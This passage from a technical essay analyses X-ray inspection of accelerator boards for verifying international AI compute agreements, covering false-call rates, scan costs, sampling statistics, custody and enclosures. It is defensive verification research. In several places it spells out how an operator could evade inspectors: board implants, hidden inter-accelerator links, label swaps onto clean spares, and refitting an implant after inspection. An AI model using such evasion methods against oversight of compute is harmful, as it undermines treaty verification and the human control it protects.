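A compromise is to scan the whole board at 30 µm and then selected areas at 10 µm. With 20 fields at 10 µm, the example board takes a little over three minutes. The coarse scan should find an added chip with a metal lead frame, but it would probably miss a bare die with aluminium wires, and a microvia 0.1 mm wide would span only three voxels.

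### How many clean boards raise an alarm

Factories also use the term false call, for a good joint that the machine flags as defective. In either sense, if the machine checks L locations and each has a small chance p of a false call, the expected number per board is Lp. If the false calls are independent, the share of clean boards with at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ ≈ 1 − exp(−Lp)

With 5,000 locations and one false call per 10,000, Lp is 0.5, so about 39 per cent of clean boards raise an alarm.

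Many boards have more locations than that. Defect figures in an older article on I-Connect007 imply that the board it describes has about 15,000 joints. At the same rate of false calls, 78 per cent of such boards would raise an alarm. Searching the whole surface of the example board in squares of 2 by 2 mm would mean checking 50,000 locations, and over 99 per cent of clean boards would then have at least one false call.

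Published false-call rates are also higher than one in 10,000. ViTrox specifies 500 to 1,000 per million, and PCB Directory lists the same range for a newer model. ViTrox doesn't specify the unit, but if it means joints, a board with 5,000 joints would average 2.5 to 5 false calls.

Users of these machines have published worse results. Castellanos, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Head in Pillow X-ray Inspection at Flextronics*, tested four types of machine in 2013 on two boards with 47 known defects. In each defect, a solder ball touched the solder on its pad without merging with it. The best machine missed 2 to 4 per cent of the defects and made 492 to 1,967 false calls per million joints. The worst missed 51 to 98 per cent, depending on the site and its settings. These joints are unusually hard to judge, and the machines are old, but the test at least counts both missed defects and false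 calls.

At the same company, Feng, Geiger and colleagues (2015) describe X-ray inspection of stacked packages in *Characterization of Solder Defects in Package-on-Package with AXI Systems*. Two machines missed 4 to 8 per cent of defects and raised more than 20,000 false calls per million joints, so staff checked each alarm with a separate X-ray machine before repairing anything. A newer machine that could perform CT flagged 30 of 216 joints, four of them wrongly, and missed one defect, as I-Connect007 reports. Its false-call rate was still about 18,500 per million joints, though four errors are too few for a reliable estimate.

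### Trading false calls for escapes

To put numbers on the choice of threshold, suppose the readings at unaltered locations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and an implant raises the reading by 5σ. For a board with 5,000 locations, the trade-off is:

| Threshold | False calls per location | Clean boards with an alarm | Implants that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1σ | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 3% |
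| 3.7σ | 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 10% |
| 4.3σ | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 23% |
| 4.8σ | 1 in 1 million | 0.5% | 40% |

In practice, a new reel of capacitors can set off the same alarm on every board, and one extreme solder joint can exceed any threshold in the table. Castellanos and colleagues measured the same trade-off between defects found and false calls on a board with 45 defects. A loose setting on one machine found none of the defects and raised no false calls. The recommended setting found 18 defects and raised seven false calls, and a more sensitive one found 29 and raised 17 false calls.

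Better categories can reduce both missed defects and false calls. The package on that board had solder balls of two sizes, and when the engineers gave each size its own limits, missed defects fell from 27 to 15 without any additional false calls. A golden reference for each joint would make the limits more specific still, but it can't remove variation in the machine. In nine scans of the same board with the same settings, the number of false calls ranged from 10 to 14.

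Implants are presumably much rarer than bad joints, so nearly every alarm will be false. If a share q of boards carries an implant, the machine finds a share d of those, and a share a of clean boards raises an alarm, then the share of alarmed boards with a real implant is

qd / (qd + (1 − q)a)

A 3.7σ threshold detects 90 per cent of implants (d = 0.9) but also flags 39 per cent of unaltered boards (a = 0.39). If one board in 10,000 has been altered, about one flagged board in 4,400 contains an implant. Raising the threshold to 4.8σ improves this to one in 85, but 40 per cent of implants are then missed.

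False calls create a lot of work for specialists, even where faults are common. In *Deep Learning Based Defect Detection for Solder Joints*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) examined 518,292 joints that an X-ray machine had flagged, of which specialists judged only about 15 per cent to be defective. The researchers also warn that people's criteria can shift as they tire. The networks they trained to filter the alarms removed two-thirds of the good joints from the specialists' queue, but in one setting the better network recognised only 88 per cent of the real defects on types of board it hadn't seen before.

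Such filters need a clear limit on what they may discard. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, set a target of removing at least 40 per cent of false calls from optical inspection while letting through at most 1 per cent of real defects. About 99 per cent of the alarms in their data were false, so a program that dismissed every alarm would be about 99 per cent accurate but would miss every real defect among them. They also found that the data changed over time, so a threshold that works in one month may fail in a later one. In tamper detection, a filter trained on factory faults, with no examples of implants, may also dismiss an implant because it resembles an ordinary false call.

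### What one inspection costs

The cost of a scan depends mainly on how many hours the machine runs and how many alarms people have to review. Let P be the machine's price, Y its life in years, m the yearly maintenance as a share of the price, H the hours of use per year and s the cost of operating staff per machine-hour. If a board takes T hours and raises A alarms, each needing r hours from a reviewer who costs w per hour, then

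cost per board = [P(1/Y + m)/H + s] T + A r w

Manufacturers rarely include prices in their specifications, so all the values below are assumptions except the scan times and alarm counts, which follow from the examples above. The board is again 500 by 400 mm, scanned in full at 10 µm.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine price | $300,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Life | 10 years | 7 years | 5 years |
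| Maintenance per year | 5% of price | 10% | 10% |
| Use per year | 6,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Operating staff per machine-hour | $10 | $25 | $80 |
| Time per board, with loading | 14 minutes | 17 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Alarms per board | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Review per alarm | 2 minutes at $60 an hour | 5 minutes at $60 an hour | 15 minutes at $100 an hour |
| Cost per board | $5 | $28 | $280 |

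Each scan costs much more if the machine is often idle. If the machine in the middle case runs for only 200 hours a year, the cost rises to about $190 per board. Preparing the inspection program, which ViTrox says takes 4 hours to 1.5 days, adds to this. At $60 an hour, 12 hours of preparation would add $0.72 per board for a batch of 1,000 identical boards, but $72 per board for a batch of ten.

Reviewing false calls can cost more than the scan itself. The middle case assumes 2.5 false calls, but checking 50,000 squares at ViTrox's upper rate would produce 50. Reviewing each for five minutes would take over four hours and cost $250, compared with about $16 for the scan. A golden reference that matches the board more closely could reduce the total cost, while faster scanning would barely change it.

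Even so, inspection costs little compared with the hardware. If we also assume that an accelerator module costs $30,000, the middle estimate is about 0.1 per cent of its price and the high estimate is 0.9 per cent. For a baseboard with eight modules, worth $240,000, the high estimate is 0.12 per cent. These figures cover only the scan and the review. The owner also pays for removing the board from its server and for the computing time lost meanwhile.

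## Inspecting every accelerator board in a governed cluster

An outside party can verify compliance with a rule on AI computing only if something reports what the accelerators are doing, such as their own firmware or a device attached to them. An operator who wants to break the rule may alter the boards so that these reports are false. Scans cost $5 to $280 each, so a verifier could afford to inspect every board in a large cluster. Getting access to the boards and making sure nobody changes them afterwards is harder.

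### What the verification proposals ask for

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes inspections of AI chips that occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors choose a random sample of chips. For each one, they check that the serial number is the one they asked for, read the saved fingerprints, and then check that nobody has physically tampered with the logging mechanism. They can do this at the data centre, or the operator can remove the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site. A neutral site would suit X-ray inspection better, because X-ray machines that take boards of this size are factory equipment.

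Shavit argues that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from an inspector. That is plausible for attacks on the chip itself, but an attack on the board can leave the chip untouched, as Hudson's replacement resistor did. Harrison and colleagues point out that board features are a hundred to a million times larger than chip features, so an operator would probably attack the board first.

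*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes "tampering detection inspections", in which inspectors pick a random sample of chips by serial number, often at short notice. Video surveillance would cover the chips in data centres, in storage and in transit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also lists inspection for signs of chip tampering. Its main precedent is the tamper-evident seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses on nuclear material. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart expect checking for tampering to be easy if the chips are already tamper-evident. But they think existing chips are probably insecure against a capable state.

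*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), applies inspection to the monitoring equipment as well. One option it describes is attaching network taps, which record the data passing between accelerators. The operator may fear being spied on through the taps, so the paper suggests that the operator physically scan them, take a random sample apart and oversee their manufacture. The verifier would routinely inspect a random sample of the taps' tamper-evident enclosures. To check the chips themselves, the paper suggests removing the layers of sampled chips one by one under a microscope.

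*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. This rating covers all physical inspection, including simple site visits. X-ray comparison of boards that have 20 or more copper layers is much less mature, since none of the scanning experiments described above included a deliberately altered trace.

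The alterations that matter are probably those that would defeat the proposed monitoring and limits. A network tap works only if the accelerators have no other way to exchange data, as does Scher and Thiergart's proposed limit on bandwidth between groups of chips. An operator could bypass either with an added cable or set of traces. It could also tamper with the line that carries firmware, or route some of the current around a power sensor. A hidden link fast enough for training would need many conductors, so inspectors should find it more easily than a swapped resistor.

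### How many boards to scan

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with eight on each board, has 12,500 boards. At 16 minutes per board, the time calculated earlier for a 10 µm scan, scanning them all takes 200,000 minutes, or about 139 machine-days. Ten machines would finish in two weeks.

That estimate is optimistic because it leaves out loading and any overlap between fields. If technicians take the modules off the baseboard to get clearer images, each module needs another 24 fields, or 1.6 minutes, which adds 111 machine-days for the cluster. With the 360 views per field that Liu and colleagues used for laminography, the baseboards alone would take about 34 machine-years.

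Scanning a random sample takes less time. If K of the N boards are altered and the verifier scans n of them, the chance of scanning at least one altered board is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b boards from a. When K is small compared with N, and f = n/N is the share of boards scanned, this is close to

P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)ᴷ, which gives f ≈ 1 − (1 − P)^(1/K)

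If ten boards are altered and the machine detects every alteration on the boards it scans, the verifier has to scan 26 per cent of the boards, or about 3,240, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered board. This takes about 36 machine-days. If only one board is altered, the verifier has to scan 95 per cent of the boards, or 11,875, for the same chance of finding it.

Real machines miss some alterations. If a scan detects an altered board with probability d, the formulas become

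P ≈ 1 − (1 − df)ᴷ and f ≈ [1 − (1 − P)^(1/K)] / d

With ten altered boards, the sample has to grow to 29 per cent if d is 0.9 and to 52 per cent if d is 0.5. With one altered board and a d of 0.9, scanning every board has only a 90 per cent chance of finding it.

The number of boards an operator would have to alter depends on the violation. Shavit estimates how many NVIDIA H100 accelerators it would take to train various models in a year. The table converts these estimates into numbers of eight-accelerator boards and shows how many of the 12,500 boards a verifier would have to scan for a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one, assuming that scans never miss an alteration.

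| Training run | Operations | H100s for one year | Boards altered | Boards to scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 | 2 | 9,700 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10²³ | 19 | 3 | 7,900 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 11 | 3,000 |
| Projected 280-billion-parameter model | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 40 | 900 |
| Projected trillion-parameter model | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 504 | 73 |

A rule aimed only at very large training runs therefore needs few scans, and scanning 73 boards takes about 20 machine-hours. A rule that also covers a run the size of GPT-3, a model from 2020, requires scanning most of the cluster. Shavit assumes that every chip runs at full speed. Real training is less efficient, so the operator would need more altered boards, which makes detection easier. Faster accelerators make detection harder because the operator needs fewer altered boards to do the same work.

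Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, checking all 100,000 accelerators once would take 100 inspectors a year, and the IAEA had only about 280 active inspectors in 2021. The 73 boards carry 584 accelerators, which one inspector could check in less than a year. Shavit's estimate covers reading logs and checking for tampering, so reviewing X-ray alarms would add to the workload.

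The formula for imperfect detection assumes that the scanner's misses are independent. If the operator hides the same bare die under the same coil on all ten boards, a machine that misses one will probably miss the other nine. If v is the probability that the method can detect this kind of implant at all, the chance of finding one is at most v, however many boards the verifier scans.

When misses are independent, the verifier does better with a high alarm threshold and a larger sample. In the earlier example of false calls, inspection at one threshold found 90 per cent of implants but raised an alarm on 39 per cent of clean boards. At a higher threshold, it found 60 per cent and raised an alarm on 0.5 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten altered boards, the verifier needs about 3,600 scans at the lower threshold, which flag about 1,400 clean boards, or about 5,400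 scans at the higher threshold, which flag only 27. The extra scanning takes 20 machine-days and saves staff more than 1,300 investigations.

False calls could also shut down accelerators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires AI hardware to be powered off if the verification methods cannot provide enough assurance about its use. If the verifier applied that rule to every flagged board until someone cleared it, the lower threshold would idle about 11,200 accelerators and the higher one about 216.

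### At the factory, on arrival and in service

| When | Condition of the board | What a scan can reveal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the factory | No cooling fitted yet | Changes by the bare-board factory or assembler, if the reference comes from elsewhere | Misses all later changes |
| On arrival | Usually in a server with cooling attached | Changes made in transit | Someone has to open the server |
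| After a repair | Already out of the server | Undeclared changes by the repairer | The operator decides which boards need repair |
| In service | Running, often with liquid cooling | Changes by the operator | Downtime, risk of damage and X-ray dose |

The factory scan is the clearest and cheapest, but it happens before the operator has handled the board. Only the last two inspections can catch an operator who alters boards after installation.

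Scanning a board already in service costs far more than the machine time. A technician has to shut down the server, remove its cold plates and refit them afterwards. If each board is out of use for one day, the cluster loses 100,000 accelerator-days, or 0.27 per cent of a year's capacity. At $2 per accelerator-hour, the lost time costs $4.8 million, or $384 per board, which is more than the high estimate for the scan itself.

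Accidents could cost even more. If one removal in 200 ruined a $240,000 board, a full in-service inspection would destroy about 62 boards, worth $15 million in total. The accident rate and the day of downtime are both assumptions that a verifier would need to measure in a pilot programme. The memory chips may tolerate only a few such scans, so the verifier can't repeat them indefinitely.

Boards sent for repair are easier to inspect because they are already out of their servers. If 5 per cent of the boards need repair each year, scanning all 625 takes about seven machine-days. The operator could avoid sending an altered board for repair, though, so the verifier still needs random samples. The verifier should also take custody of scrapped boards. Otherwise the operator could declare an altered board broken and destroy it as soon as the inspectors select it.

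### Tying the images to the physical board

In a case over the smuggling of Supermicro servers, charged in the US in 2026, the accused allegedly used dummy servers and moved serial labels, a much simpler deception than an implant. The case is separate from Bloomberg's disputed reports of spy chips on Supermicro boards. If the allegations are true, they show why a verifier can't rely on labels. An auditor who counts machines and reads labels could seem to find every expected server while the real ones were elsewhere.

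The same trick would defeat random sampling. Suppose an operator has ten altered boards and ten clean spares. Whenever the inspectors select an altered board, the operator moves its label to a spare and presents the spare. The spare matches the design, so the scan finds no difference, and even inspecting every board would not help. The sampling formulas are valid only if the board scanned is the one the inspectors chose.

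A number burned into the chip is harder to move than a label. The inspector can also send the chip a random message to sign with its private key, which a non-working dummy can't do. Scher and Thiergart note that H100s have such a key, but that it is unclear how well it resists extraction. Someone who extracted the key could use it to sign messages from another chip. The signature also identifies only the accelerator, so a technician could unplug eight genuine modules from an altered baseboard and fit them to a clean one just before the inspection.

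The X-ray image can identify the baseboard, because no two boards have identical solder joints. Suppose software measures 1,000 solder balls and subtracts the average size for each position. If the remaining differences are random, the correlation between two different boards will usually be within about 0.03 of zero, so a correlation of 0.5 with the factory image would be strong evidence that the board is the same one. Years of heating and cooling may change the joints, so the method would need testing on boards that have aged in use. Replacing a large package would require a new record. Reflective-particle tags, described earlier for arms-control equipment, could identify the board without another X-ray scan.

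### Custody after the scan

A clean scan becomes less informative as soon as the board leaves the scanner. An implant like Hudson's takes seconds to swap, so an operator with an hour's notice could remove it before the inspection and put it back afterwards. The verifier should seal the selected servers, or put them under camera surveillance, before announcing which ones it chose.

Scher and Thiergart propose jointly monitored entrances, cameras inside the data centre that focus on the chips, and a documented chain of custody from the chip factory onward. Cameras can show that a technician opened a server, but the technician's hands or the chassis may hide the work. An unexplained opening is still a good reason to scan that server next.

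Sealed enclosures offer closer protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes enclosures that show signs of tampering from those that respond to it by disabling the accelerator. A third kind derives a secret key from physical irregularities in the enclosure, so that opening it corrupts the key. Manufacturers have used secure enclosures for decades to protect small cryptographic processors. Nobody has publicly broken the two devices the paper discusses, from IBM and Private Machines, but it is unclear how well they would resist an attack by a state.

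*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an enclosure that contains the AI chip, its memory and a second processor that checks compliance. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the system erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses on it. One enclosure could hold several AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that an enclosure for AI chips must remove much more heat than one for ordinary computers, without weakening the security boundary. A liquid-cooled enclosure, for example, needs openings for its pipes, and someone has to be able to service them.

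The best time to scan a board is just before it is sealed in its enclosure, because the enclosure would also protect any implant left inside. Scher and Thiergart estimate that an enclosure with a separate secure processor could take one to two years to develop, plus about a year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. Fitting the enclosures requires temporary access to every chip anyway, so the verifier could add a full scan without shutting down the servers a second time.

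### Apple's use of imaging and custody

Apple combines several of these measures on its own servers. As described earlier, it images servers before sealing them and checks them under observation when they arrive. Apple then issues a certificate for keys rooted in the server's processor, and users' devices refuse to send data to a server without a valid certificate. This ties the inspection to hardware that can prove its identity. Apple also routes requests so that an attacker can't steer a chosen person's data to an altered server, which makes altering only a few servers less useful.

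Ernst & Young audited the controls over this process for the year to April 2026 and judged them effective. The controls include custody of the hardware throughout its life, five checks on each server and approval by staff from three Apple teams. The audit did not cover physical security at sites run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, where Apple relies partly on those companies' own audit reports. Neither Apple's description nor the audit report discloses the image resolution, the detection rate, the number of false calls or whether Apple uses X-rays, so outsiders can't tell how small an implant would have to be to escape detection. The audit report is intended only for Apple and certain customers and researchers, so a treaty inspector could not simply rely on it.

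### Firmware and boards that distrust their own wiring

Imaging can't rule out altered firmware, so the verifier needs other checks. The verifier can require the chips to accept only signed firmware, but an operator might install the approved version just before the inspection. Shavit therefore suggests that chips may have to prove remotely, before the inspection date, that they have been updated. Baker and colleagues suggest an irreversible counter on the chip that advances whenever the chip runs without approved firmware. They also warn that malicious firmware may give false reports about itself. To rule this out, inspectors may have to open sampled chips and read the memory that holds the first program run at startup.

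Better board design can reduce the need for imaging. Harrison and colleagues recommend that processors treat the board's digital signals as untrusted. Besides using the encryption described earlier, processors would check the signature on firmware when they load it. Hudson's implant could then stop the BMC from starting but could not take it over. Harrison and colleagues reviewed more than 50 attacks on circuit boards and concluded that careful design and implementation could prevent most of them.

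The most useful examples are games consoles, because the person holding the machine is the suspected attacker, as in a governed cluster. The first Xbox sent a secret key unencrypted between two chips. Microsoft had assumed that the connection was too fast for amateurs to read, but hackers read it and published the key. On the Xbox 360, attackers added a chip that sent a very short pulse down the processor's reset line just as the processor was checking its software, which made unauthentic software pass the check. Microsoft stopped this attack only in the final revision of the board, using random delays, repeated checks and better filtering inside the processor.

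An operator with 100,000 accelerators already installed can't wait for a better revision, because replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. The security of current chips is also doubtful. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for protecting data and verifying hardware. Harrison and colleagues accept that systems a state might attack also need protection against tampering inside the chips.

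Cryptography leaves gaps beyond the power regulators and simple logic chips mentioned earlier. An implant can destroy a board without reading its data. Encryption also can't stop a hidden link between accelerators if the operator controls both ends and wants them to communicate. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier's network tap can't read encrypted traffic unless the operator discloses the keys, and they would confine those keys to chips under the operator's supervision. Imaging remains useful for finding hidden links and changes to power and control lines.

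### Scan every board or a sample?

The case for scanning every board is strongest before the cluster enters service. A single altered board may be enough to leak a valuable model or disrupt a training run, and a small random sample would probably miss it. Scanning every board also gives each one its own reference for later comparisons. Scanning at the factory doesn't require removing cold plates or interrupting computing, so the middle estimate is $28 per board, or $350,000 for the cluster, which is about 0.01 per cent of the value of its accelerators.

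Once the cluster is running, sampling with seals and attestation is a better use of money than inspecting every board. In attestation, a chip signs a report on its own hardware and firmware. A large hidden training run needs hundreds of altered boards, so a small sample will probably include one of them. Repeated sampling also helps detect smaller violations. If the verifier scans 73 random boards every month and detects every altered board it scans, it has a 54 per cent chance of finding at least one of 11 altered boards within a year. Between inspections, the verifier relies on seals and cameras to expose changes, and these can fail.

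Apple chose a similar approach when it extended its service to NVIDIA accelerators in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes a ledger of all the hardware, to which entries can be added but not removed. Security mechanisms from at least two independent vendors have to support the attestation of components that could leak user data. The announcement mentions no imaging. Apple wants to protect users' data from attackers, whereas a treaty verifier has to consider that the operator, chip designer and manufacturer might all cooperate with the same government.

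Some equipment is worth scanning in full even when it is already in service. Shavit proposes small trusted clusters, as do Baker and colleagues, which both sides secure and use to re-run parts of a declared training job. One altered board in such a cluster could leak the operator's secrets or falsify the verifier's results. A trusted cluster of 1,000 accelerators has only 125 boards, and a 10 µm scan of all of them takes about 33 machine-hours. Ten machines could finish even the slow laminography scan in less than two weeks.
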